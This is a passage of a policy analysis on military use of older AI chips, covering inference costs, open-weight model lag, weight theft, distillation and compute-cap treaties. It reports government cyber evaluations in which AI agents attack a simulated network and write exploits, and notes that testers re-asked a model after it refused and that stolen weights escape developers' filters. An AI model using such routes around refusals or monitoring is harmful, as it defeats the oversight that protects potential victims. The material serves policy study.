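LoRA is no longer a good substitute for full fine-tuning at this scale. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter and that text contains about 1 bit per token. By that rough measure, the 830-million-parameter adapter could absorb around 1.7 billion tokens, and 300 billion tokens is about 180 times as many. A model doesn't have to memorise its training text to benefit from it, so the real limit is probably higher. The state would still need full fine-tuning, which takes 16 bytes of memory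 per parameter. A ten-month run would also have about 50 incidents at the DumpsterCluster's rate.

A state with 10,000 V100s could in principle finish the same run in four days, so a large government could still do it. Many armed forces would run out of text before they ran out of compute. The intelligence service in the earlier example, which collected a million messages a day, would need 600 days to gather 300 billion tokens.

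## Where older chips fall short: long documents, reasoning models and many agents

Most of the inference jobs described so far are short, such as answering a tenant's letter or labelling an intercepted message. Newer models can also read whole books, write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and act as agents on tasks that last for days. These jobs need more arithmetic or memory, and the V100 is short of both.

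### Reading 100,000 tokens

Llama 3.1 70B accepts up to 128,000 tokens, enough for a short book. Processing a document of 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, takes 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. At half their peak speed, eight V100s would need 28 seconds and eight H100s would need 3.5 seconds.

That leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Erdil gives a formula for it, which for this model comes to:

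> attention FLOP per token = 4 × layers × width × earlier tokens

The width is how many numbers each layer passes on for every token. With 80 layers and a width of 8,192, each earlier token adds 2.6 million FLOP to the work of processing a new one. In a 700-token letter, attention adds less than 1% to the work. In the long document, the average token has 50,000 others before it, so attention adds 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and nearly doubles the total. With attention included, the V100s need 54 seconds and the H100s need 7.

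The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the document's length. A model with these dimensions would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a million tokens, which would take the eight V100s 48 minutes.

The V100 would probably run at less than half of its peak speed. On long inputs with the 8-billion-parameter model, Cao and colleagues' V100s reached about 22% of their peak and their H100s about 47%. At those rates, the V100s would take two minutes to process the 100,000-token document, while the H100s would still take about 7 seconds. But the longest input in those tests was 1,259 tokens, so they show little about how attention would affect speed at 100,000 tokens.

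Slow links can add to the delay. If the eight V100s are in two groups of four, connected by 100-gigabit network cards, tensor parallelism across all eight would spend about 37 more seconds exchanging partial results. A pipeline avoids most of this, because the first chips can start on the next part of the document while the later ones finish the previous part.

### Storing what the model has read

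The KV cache is a bigger problem than the wait. For each token, every layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values. In Llama 3.1 70B, each set has 8 groups of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes each:

> cache per token = 2 × 80 layers × 8 groups × 128 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 MB

The whole document therefore takes up 33 GB. After loading the model at 8 bits per parameter, eight 16 GB V100s have 58 GB left, enough for one such document, while eight H100s have room for 17.

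One analyst working alone would hardly notice the difference while the model writes. The V100s read 103 GB for each new token instead of 70 GB, which lowers their maximum speed from 103 to 70 tokens a second. The three V100s in the hobbyist's test slowed by a similar proportion on a very long input. With many analysts, the H100s' lead in total output grows from 3.7 times to about 10 by the same calculation, because they can generate text for 17 analysts at once.

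Siavashi and colleagues measured the share of time spent on attention as batch size grows, running Qwen3-14B on an H100 with inputs of 16,384 tokens. Attention's share rose from 10.5% with one request to 49.5% with 32.

Some newer models need much smaller caches. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version of the keys and values, which by Erdil's description would take about 6 GB for the same document. But this method makes attention during decode take four times as much arithmetic. By the model's published dimensions, each byte of cache needs about 256 FLOP. That is above the V100's balance point of 139 but below the H100's 295, so the V100 is limited by arithmetic speed rather than bandwidth. On this part of the work, the H100 would be about 7 times as fast as the V100, instead of 3.7 times.

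Operators can also keep a document's cache, so that the system processes only the new text when someone asks a second question. Each of Cao and colleagues' servers has 256 GB of ordinary memory, enough for seven of the 33 GB caches, and copying one back to the graphics cards should take about a second. This would help with an intelligence archive that analysts consult repeatedly.

### Models that write before they answer

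A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it gives its answer. DeepSeek's training examples for R1 averaged 5,355 tokens, about 18 times the length of the housing office's reply. At the speeds calculated earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model, eight V100s would take a minute and a half to write that many tokens, and eight H100s would take 37 seconds.

Longer answers also reduce how many people a system can serve at once. The eight V100s have enough spare memory for about 177 users with 1,000-token conversations, but only 33 with 5,355-token conversations.

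Longer outputs greatly increase the number of chips a large service needs. Writing a 100-token summary of each of a million intercepted messages took about 19 V100s with the 8-billion-parameter model. Writing 5,355 tokens about each message instead would take nearly 1,000. This estimate is high because DeepSeek's examples include many hard mathematics and programming problems, and deciding whether a message is relevant should need less reasoning.

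The extra writing can improve accuracy, as OpenAI's 2024 results for o1, its first reasoning model, show. On a competition mathematics test, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a scoring model to choose from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The first gain, of nine percentage points, therefore took 64 times as much computing, and the second took far more still.

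Old chips are better suited to making many attempts at a problem and choosing among them than to making one very long attempt, because the attempts can run side by side. By the earlier calculations, eight V100s could write 64 attempts of 5,355 tokens each in about four minutes, running them in two batches. An army would have difficulty choosing among the results. Separate attempts at a mathematics problem can reach the same correct answer, but 64 plans for moving a brigade will all be different, and even where answers match, the most common one may be wrong.

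### Agents that run for days

Agents combine long inputs with long outputs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which Anthropic gave nine agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They closed 97% of the performance gap they were given, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

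The result suggests that using a lot of inference can achieve much on a suitable problem. However, it comes from a single task, which the company that sells the model chose and reported, and the comparison doesn't show how much worse the agents would have done with less compute.

If the agents split the time equally, each ran for 89 hours. Eight V100s generate text about 2.4 times more slowly than eight H100s, so an 89-hour run spent entirely on generating text would take almost nine days on the V100s. But agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to finish, which reduces the difference.

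Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, a research group that tests AI agents, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. This often-quoted figure can't be converted into tokens or chip-hours because METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, and the agent may finish much sooner.

The number of agents matters more than the length of each run. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Those agents did research and engineering, not military work, but the figure shows how many agents one organisation with plenty of modern chips can find a use for.

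### What 10,000 V100s could do

Suppose a state has 10,000 V100s with 16 GB each, enough for about 78 clusters like the one Cao and colleagues built. At their March 2026 prices it would cost about $1.7 million, though an order that large would surely push prices up. The cards alone would draw 3 megawatts at their rated power. At the original cluster's breakdown rate, there would be about 12 breakdowns a day. Cao and colleagues recommend keeping 10% more cards than the work requires, which here means another 1,000.

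How many H100s is this stock worth? The answer depends heavily on what is being compared:

| Basis of comparison | Output of 10,000 V100s with a 70B model | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Reported output, long inputs and short answers | 118,000 tokens a second | 48 |
| Reported output, short inputs and long answers | 198,000 tokens a second | 153 |
| Reported output, real conversations | 275,000 tokens a second | 418 |
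| Peak arithmetic | – | 1,260 |
| Memory capacity | – | 2,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | – | 2,690 |

The highest figure is 56 times the lowest. The hardware comparisons assume that both chips use the same share of their capacity, but in the long-input test they didn't. The reported output corresponds to 35% of the H100's peak arithmetic speed but only 1.3% of the V100's. This roughly 27-fold difference matches the gap between 48 and 1,260.

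The V100s' small memories and their software probably explain part of this difference, and inconsistent token counting may exaggerate it. If the V100s' long-input figure leaves out input tokens, the stock would equal about 520 H100s on that test instead of 48.

Storing the model at 8 bits per parameter instead of 16 would also help. By the memory calculation used earlier for long answers, this would nearly triple the V100s' output. The stock would then be equivalent to about 430 H100s, up from about 170, even if the H100s also used 8 bits.

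A better test would settle much of this. It would count tokens read and written separately, run both kinds of chip on current software with enough requests to keep each busy, and include documents far longer than 1,259 tokens. Until somebody runs such a test, a few hundred H100s is the most reasonable estimate for ordinary chat and document work. The figure of 2,690 would require perfect software and users who never need much memory.

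### How many agents that makes

At 118,000 tokens a second, the stock could in principle run about 2,400 agents writing 50 tokens a second each, which is 8% of the number Anthropic reported. At the rate for long answers, it could run almost 4,000.

These figures are totals divided by 50, and the cluster as Cao and colleagues built it could not deliver them. With a 16-bit model, its pipeline limits each agent to about 6 tokens a second, however many cards there are. To reach 50 tokens a second, the operator would need tensor parallelism. A calculation suggests that four V100s with fast links could write about 60 tokens a second with a 4-bit model.

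Memory might become the limit before speed does. An agent with a history of 100,000 tokens needs 33 GB of cache. If the stock is split into 1,250 groups of eight cards, and each group runs its own 8-bit copy of the model, each group has room for only one such agent. With histories of 20,000 tokens, each group could hold eight agents, or 10,000 in all. Keeping 30,000 of the 100,000-token histories in memory would take nearly a petabyte, six times the cards' total memory. A model with compressed caches like DeepSeek's would need about a fifth of that.

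But agents may not need 50 tokens a second all day. Anthropic screens every action its agents take, and Soni reports more than a billion screening decisions in August. If each decision covered a single action by one of the 30,000 agents, the average agent acted about once every 80 seconds. At 500 tokens per action, each agent would generate only 6 tokens a second, and all 30,000 together would generate about 190,000. Ten thousand V100s could just about manage that with a 70-billion-parameter model. At 4,000 tokens per action, which is plausible for a reasoning model, the demand would be eight times as high. The reports don't give token counts, and Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, which may have far more than 70 billion parameters.

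The choice of model can matter as much as the number of chips. If every three cards in the stock ran Qwen 3.6 35B as fast as the hobbyist's three did, the state could run 3,300 agents at more than 50 tokens a second each, without batching.

### Work that can wait until morning

Much intelligence work doesn't need quick replies. An analyst who wants a summary of captured documents needs the system to get through all of them by eight in the morning, but doesn't care whether each one takes seven seconds or two minutes.

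In a ten-hour night, the 10,000 V100s could process about 42,000 documents of 100,000 tokens each if they kept up the reported 118,000 tokens a second, or about 370,000 if they reached 22% of their peak speed, with attention included. At the reported rate, the 70-billion-parameter model could process the day's million intercepted messages in only 71 minutes, so the state wouldn't need a smaller model to discard most of them first.

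A strong argument for taking old chips seriously is that they can be used to translate archives, search satellite surveys and study an enemy's equipment. Operators can also use methods that are too slow for a conversation, such as having a model attempt each hard question many times.

But delay is a problem when targets can move, because a list that arrives the next morning may describe vehicles that have left. Overnight processing is also too slow for missile warning, live translation or stopping an intruder who is already inside a network. Even for work that can wait, the backlog will keep growing if a service collects more each day than its chips can process in 24 hours.

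### Which military uses old chips can serve

The table rates each use from the earlier list on speed and volume. It assumes the stock of 10,000 V100s for everything except drones and missiles. "Served slowly" means the chips can do the work, but late or on a smaller scale. The ratings don't measure whether the model's answers are good enough.

| Use | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition on drones and missiles | Served | A 16 nm module can run a small detector, with less accuracy or fewer images a second than a newer chip allows |
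| Sorting imagery | Served | A thousand live video feeds need about 280 V100s at 22% of peak speed |
| Targeting aids | Served slowly | 1,000 targets a day need about 20 V100s, but an answer with long reasoning takes a minute or more |
| Sorting intercepted text | Served | A 70B model can read a million messages in 71 minutes |
| Transcription and translation | Served | Transcribing a million recordings a day needs about six V100s at 22% of peak speed |
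| Document search and questions | Served | Short passages are easy; reading a whole book first takes one or two minutes |
| Staff writing and planning | Served slowly at the largest scale | The stock can process 10 to 24 billion tokens a day, against 0.7 to 30 billion for American-scale use |
| Cyber monitoring | Served | The models are small |
| Cyber agents, up to a few thousand | Served slowly | Each agent writes less than half as fast as on H100s, and long histories fill the memory |
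| Cyber agents, tens of thousands at 50 tokens a second | Not served | 30,000 would need 1.5 million tokens a second, or 76,000 V100s at the reported rate for long answers |
| Weapons research | Served slowly | Simulations and fine-tuning can run for days or weeks |
| Developing new frontier models | Not served | Pre-training needs more arithmetic and faster links than the stock has |

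## Whether existing, copied or stolen models are enough

An armed force with only older chips can't train a frontier model, so it has to use someone else's model, usually one its rivals have already improved on. Analysts disagree about how much that matters.

### Newest models or widest use

In his 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that if China can't get millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies will have the most powerful models, at least for a time. He said that lead could then become permanent, because AI systems can help build better AI systems.

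Cheaper training may not help followers catch up. Amodei, quoted in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* from CSIS, a Washington research institute, says companies spend the savings on "training smarter models". In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho doubts that developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can make up for it with better methods. His reasons are that finding better methods takes many experiments, which also need computing power, and that the leaders can copy good ideas as easily as the followers can.

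These are reasons to think that states without advanced chips won't build the best models, but it doesn't follow that the side with the best model wins.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) studies how electricity changed armed forces and argues that such general-purpose technologies have broad but delayed effects, which depend on advances in many related industries. If AI follows the same pattern, an army that uses a good model in every headquarters could do better than one that uses an excellent model in a few. But Ding and Dafoe also expect the gains to go to armed forces with a strong industrial base in the technology, so a state couldn't get them just by copying a model.

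Whether an existing, copied or stolen model is enough depends partly on the task. An older model's translations remain just as useful even if the enemy has a better translator. But the model may be less useful for attacking a computer network if the defender uses a newer one to find and fix the same vulnerabilities.

### How far behind the free models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the gap between open and closed models shows how much a state loses by relying on free ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many test results into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

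A single model's lag is harder to measure. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That put it between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so it was roughly five to eight months behind. The score's margin of error, from 148.4 to 159.3, is wider than the 8-point gap.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, looked at cyber skills separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading Chinese models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

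The gap may have stopped shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, was six to seven months behind. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so Epoch's higher figure doesn't prove that the gap has grown.

A lag of half a year matters little for most of the military jobs described earlier. The PLA researchers behind ChatBIT were still working with a model from 2023. In the industry newsletter *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (August 2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A model that meets the needs of paying programmers can probably also draft a logistics plan.

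### When one generation decides the result

Half a year can matter much more in cyber operations. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 computers, called The Last Ones, and had AI agents try to take it over. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agents start with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

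The table combines results from AISI's test of GLM-5.2, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.

| Model | Release | Open-weight | Average steps out of 32 | Completed attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No | 16 | 0 |
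| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | No | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Yes | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Yes | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models as of July 2026 | – | No | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack, came only two months after Opus 4.6. An attacker who gets halfway may still steal some passwords, but doesn't control the whole network until the attack is complete.

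Three months later, Kimi K3, a free model, also completed the attack. It succeeded in one of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten, a difference that could easily be luck. However, K3's average of 17 steps is closer to Opus 4.6's than to Mythos Preview's, and the best American models were far ahead of K3 by then.

K3 did worse at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

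An attacker with a weaker model can try repeatedly. If K3 has a 10% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success. The attempts could run in parallel on old chips, and AISI estimated that one full-length attempt would cost only $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But AISI's network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a guarded network, defenders might block further attempts after the first failure. Repeated attempts also don't help if the model can't write the exploit it needs.

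These tests provide little evidence of how even the best models would perform against well-defended targets. Epoch AI describes sceptics who argue that the release of GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe, even though it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. That is some evidence against treating one model generation as decisive, but the public version of GPT-5.5 has safeguards that AISI and CAISI switch off for their tests.

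An older model can also succeed when defenders are slow. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received them. Working from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, since the fix shows where to look. Many organisations, including armed forces, take weeks or months to install updates, so a model half a year behind the frontier could still be dangerous to them.

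### Downloading an open-weight model

The easiest way to get a capable model is to download one. Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters soon after its July launch. At 4 bits each, the 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB, so storing them would require 88 V100s with 16 GB of memory each, before counting scale factors and the KV cache. A cluster like Cao and colleagues' could therefore hold the model, although nobody seems to have tried.

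K3's licence would not stop a foreign army from using the model. According to TechInformed, the licence sets conditions for large commercial services but exempts internal use. Moonshot could hardly enforce it against an army anyway. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, AISI's testers asked again. A developer also can't withdraw a model once people have copies of it.

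The user still has to supply the software to run the model. Moonshot recommends vLLM and two other programs for K3, and a V100 owner would face the problems with new releases described earlier. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that developers seldom publish their training data or training code. Without them, a state can fine-tune the model but can't rebuild it or check whether somebody trained it to behave badly in certain situations, which is a security risk for an army using a rival's model.

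Updates depend on the developer's willingness to keep releasing them. Ho points out that companies keep changing their minds about open releases: Alibaba has moved towards closed models, while Baidu dropped its commitment to them after DeepSeek's success. The developer also needs modern chips. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, senior White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 processors despite American export controls. Whether or not that is true, Kimi K3 is not evidence that a state could make such a model on old chips.

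### Stealing a model's parameters

Of these routes, only theft could give a state the newest closed model itself. In July 2026, that would have meant a model that finished AISI's simulated attack in six or seven of ten attempts, instead of one. A thief would also avoid the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, because those run as separate programs on the developer's servers.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal a model's parameters, including bribing staff, breaking into servers and tampering with hardware. It sets out five levels of security, each designed for stronger attackers than the last. The highest is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, which might involve 1,000 people and a billion dollars. The report concludes that reaching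 that level would take years of work and some protections that don't exist yet.

The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. Copying 1.4 TB over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take 13 days, long enough that somebody might notice it.

The confirmed cases of models getting out without permission are leaks by people with legitimate access. In 2023 Meta gave the first Llama to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. In early 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's parameters. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since neither the thief nor the victim would be eager to announce it.

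Running a stolen model would take more work than running a downloaded open one. Closed developers don't publish their models' designs or the software that runs them, so a thief would have to steal or reconstruct those too. The developer will have tuned the model and software for its own modern hardware, and the model may be much larger than K3. A state using V100s might spend months getting it to run, and would have to steal each update as well.

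### Copying through a rival's answers

Distillation requires only a closed model's answers as training data, so the copier doesn't have to break in and steal the model's weights. It also takes little compute compared with pre-training.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of doing this with Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to VentureBeat, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, mostly about programming and agent tasks. Anthropic also said that technical details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Just Security reports that OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek employees in a statement to a congressional committee.

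In April the White House issued a memo on "adversarial distillation". In July Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to develop K3, saying "we have information" to that effect (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026).

Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. It acknowledges on its website that K3 is weaker overall than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't show how Moonshot trained it. A response from Fudan University in Shanghai to the April memo presents the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls.

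Both American companies have a commercial interest in the accusations, and outsiders can't check their account records. Anthropic gives enough specific detail that large-scale collection probably happened, but not enough to show how much the collected data improved the Chinese models. Distillation itself is a normal method. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate", and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defends legitimate distillation while accusing Moonshot of theft.

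DeepSeek's own experiments show how much a student model can learn. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Ho compares their scores:

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Standard mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
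| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distilled copies of R1 are useful for someone with old chips. At 4 bits, R1 needs at least 21 V100s with 16 GB each, while the 32-billion-parameter copy fits on two and keeps most of R1's score. The smaller copies do well on standard mathematics but lose much more on harder tests. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind. For example, OpenAI's "mini" models are often weak on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

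Ho estimates that distillation probably cuts the computing needed for broad ability severalfold, but less than tenfold. It also doesn't replace all the trial-and-error training that agents need, which old chips are badly suited to.

Cyber skills may be among the abilities that distillation doesn't transfer. The Decoder suggests that K3 is so far behind on exploits because Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so Claude's answers contain few examples to learn from. That is plausible, but nobody outside Moonshot knows what K3 learned from, and it may simply be a weaker model whose limits show up on the hardest tasks. If The Decoder is right, distillation is a poor way for an army to get the abilities that developers guard most closely.

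Distillation also depends on access to the original model, so a model that only trusted customers can use is much harder to copy this way. According to Fortune (2026), the US government temporarily put export controls on Fable and the related Mythos model, and at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners.

### How long a copied model stays useful

A copied model keeps its capabilities but falls behind as other models get better, so its relative value depends on how fast they improve.

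OpenAI's best models gained about 8 points on Epoch's scores between August 2025 and April 2026, or about a point a month. If that rough pace continued, a state that copied a model 8 points behind the frontier and never replaced it would be about 20 points behind a year later. If an international agreement stopped all progress, the state would still be only 8 points behind.

A cap on training compute would probably slow progress without stopping it. CSIS cites an estimate that AI methods improve threefold a year and the computing used grows 4.6-fold, for a combined gain of almost 14-fold. Suppose that a cap stopped the growth in computing, methods kept improving at the same rate, and each multiplication of the combined figure added the same number of points. Progress would then run at about 42% of its old speed, and the copied model would be 13 points behind after a year instead of 20. (Better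 methods also depend on experiments, so a cap might slow those too.)

A working cap would therefore keep a copied model competitive for longer. This would most benefit a state that has stolen one very good model and can't easily steal another. A state that relies on open releases would gain less, because without a cap it could keep downloading new models and stay roughly four months behind.

Even under a cap, the copy would lose some of its value for cyber operations, because defenders could use the extra time to find and fix the flaws that models of that generation can exploit, even if they never got a better model themselves. It would lose less of its value for translation and image sorting. New slang and new vehicles will gradually make such a model less accurate, but a state can fine-tune it on recent examples, and eight V100s are enough for that.

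## What an agreement limiting only training compute would leave untouched

A training-compute cap forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP. No government seems to have adopted one, but some have used training-compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the main ones as 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, which is in force, and 10²⁶ FLOP in an American executive order that has since been revoked. Neither threshold attaches any duty to inference.

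### Checking a cap

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the first detailed scheme for checking a cap on training compute between countries that don't trust each other. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally record the model parameters held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep the training data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read the records, and test whether the declared training would have produced those parameters. Chip-making countries would also track each chip from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

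Random inspection can detect a very large run because the run occupies many chips. If a banned run used a tenth of a country's chips, inspecting 30 chips at random would find at least one of the run's chips 96% of the time. But if a fine-tuning job used eight chips out of 10,000, the same inspection would find one of those eight only about 2% of the time.

Shavit excludes small training runs, fine-tuning and the use of copied models from the scheme. Enforcing rules on those would mean monitoring people's personal computers, which Shavit calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Hundreds of thousands of AI chips had also been sold by 2023, and many of them, presumably including V100s, lack the security features the scheme needs.

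*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar process, in which inspectors locate the AI chips, exclude sites that couldn't do a large training run, and check the rest. At those remaining sites, the owner would account for enough chip-hours to show that too few are left for a banned run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could help by producing signed measurements of their work.

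Another method limits how fast a group of chips can exchange data with the outside. Scher and Thiergart's example is 128 chips with fast links to each other and slow links to everything else. A group running inference sends out only text, which at the DumpsterCluster's speed with a 70-billion-parameter model is a few kilobytes a second. Fully training that model across several groups normally requires exchanging about 140 GB of corrections at every step. The limit therefore blocks large training runs and hardly affects inference. It wouldn't stop fine-tuning within a group, since 128 V100s can fully fine-tune a model of that size.

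### What stays lawful

Under an agreement that limits only training compute, an armed force could run any existing model on as many chips as it could get. It could also copy models, fine-tune them and train small ones from scratch.

The ChatBIT-sized fine-tuning job with a 70-billion-parameter model took 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the EU's threshold is about 240,000 times higher. Image detectors also need little training compute. Training the largest YOLOv8 model with 100 passes over a million images would use about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a cap on training compute would have no effect on target recognition, one of the best-documented military uses of AI.

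The cap would also preserve existing inequalities in computing power. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 V100s can do about as much ordinary work as a few hundred H100s. A state with a million H100s could therefore run thousands of times as many copies of the same open-weight model as a state with 10,000 V100s. Copied models would become outdated more slowly under a cap, so the number of copies a state can run might matter more than it does now.

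### The draft treaty

A much broader proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training, AI research and unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

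The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10²². It limits further training of models made before the agreement to 10²³ FLOP. The draft adds this stricter limit because developers had already made 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and had published many of them. The coalition couldn't stop people from using these models, but it could stop large changes to them.

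The table applies these rules, and a hypothetical cap at the EU's figure, to jobs from earlier chapters.

| Job | FLOP | Cap at 10²⁵ | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8B model on the housing office's letters | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | Lawful | Lawful without approval |
| Fine-tuning a 70B model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | Lawful | Lawful without approval |
| Fine-tuning a 70B model on a dataset the size of R1's | 1.8 × 10²¹ | Lawful | Lawful without approval |
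| Reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero | about 1.3 × 10²² | Lawful | Needs approval |
| Continued pre-training of an existing 70B model on 300 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10²³ | Lawful | Banned |
| Training Llama 3 8B from scratch | 7.2 × 10²³ | Lawful | Needs approval |
| Training GPT-4 | around 10²⁵ | At the limit | Banned |

The ChatBIT-sized job uses about 1/240 of the compute that would need approval. Without approval, a state could therefore adapt a model to its own reports and languages, but it couldn't train an old model thoroughly in a new field.

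The figure for reinforcement learning is a rough estimate that assumes R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts averaged 8,000 tokens and the model used 37 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek's chips could have done nearly 30 times as much arithmetic in the hours the job took, so a limit on FLOP would restrict reinforcement learning less than a limit on chip-hours would.

An army could find it hard to get approval. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree to the training on site, and the coalition's staff would have access to the code and data. Few armed forces would let a rival see data that included their intelligence reports. Unless the coalition granted an exemption, the approval rule might in effect ban secret military training above 10²² FLOP.

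The draft also covers older chips, because it counts any chip made at 28 nm or finer as "advanced". That includes the V100, the K80, Google's first TPU, and the 14 nm chips from Groq and Dongfang Suanxin. The 28 nm chips among these count as legacy products under American trade law. Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory, and members couldn't sell any advanced chip to a non-member without permission.

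### A second-hand cluster almost on the line

Under the draft, members would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, keep it at a declared site and accept monitoring. The draft measures computing power by peak 16-bit performance, which is 989 TFLOP/s for an H100, so the threshold is 15,824 TFLOP/s. An earlier version, *Article II* on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rounded the H100 figure up to 990 and set the threshold at 15,840.

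The DumpsterCluster's 128 V100s, at 125 TFLOP/s each, total 16,000 TFLOP/s, which is 1% over either figure. According to a caption in their paper, Cao and colleagues have two such groups of 128. If both are in the same building, the total is twice the limit. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a limit of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. The 128 V100s have 2,048 GB, which is 60% over that limit.

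Under the draft, this cluster counts as slightly more than 16 H100s. With a 70-billion-parameter model, its reported output equals that of only 0.6 to 5 H100s, depending on the workload. The cluster can still do useful military work, such as sorting a million intercepted messages a day on 58 of its cards.

The next table compares the cluster and other systems from earlier chapters with both limits.

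| System | Arithmetic, as a share of the limit | Memory, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 48 V100s, enough to hold Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits | 38% | 60% |
| 58 V100s, sorting a million messages a day | 46% | 73% |
| 128 V100s, the DumpsterCluster | 101% | 160% |
| 8 B200s | 114% | 120% |
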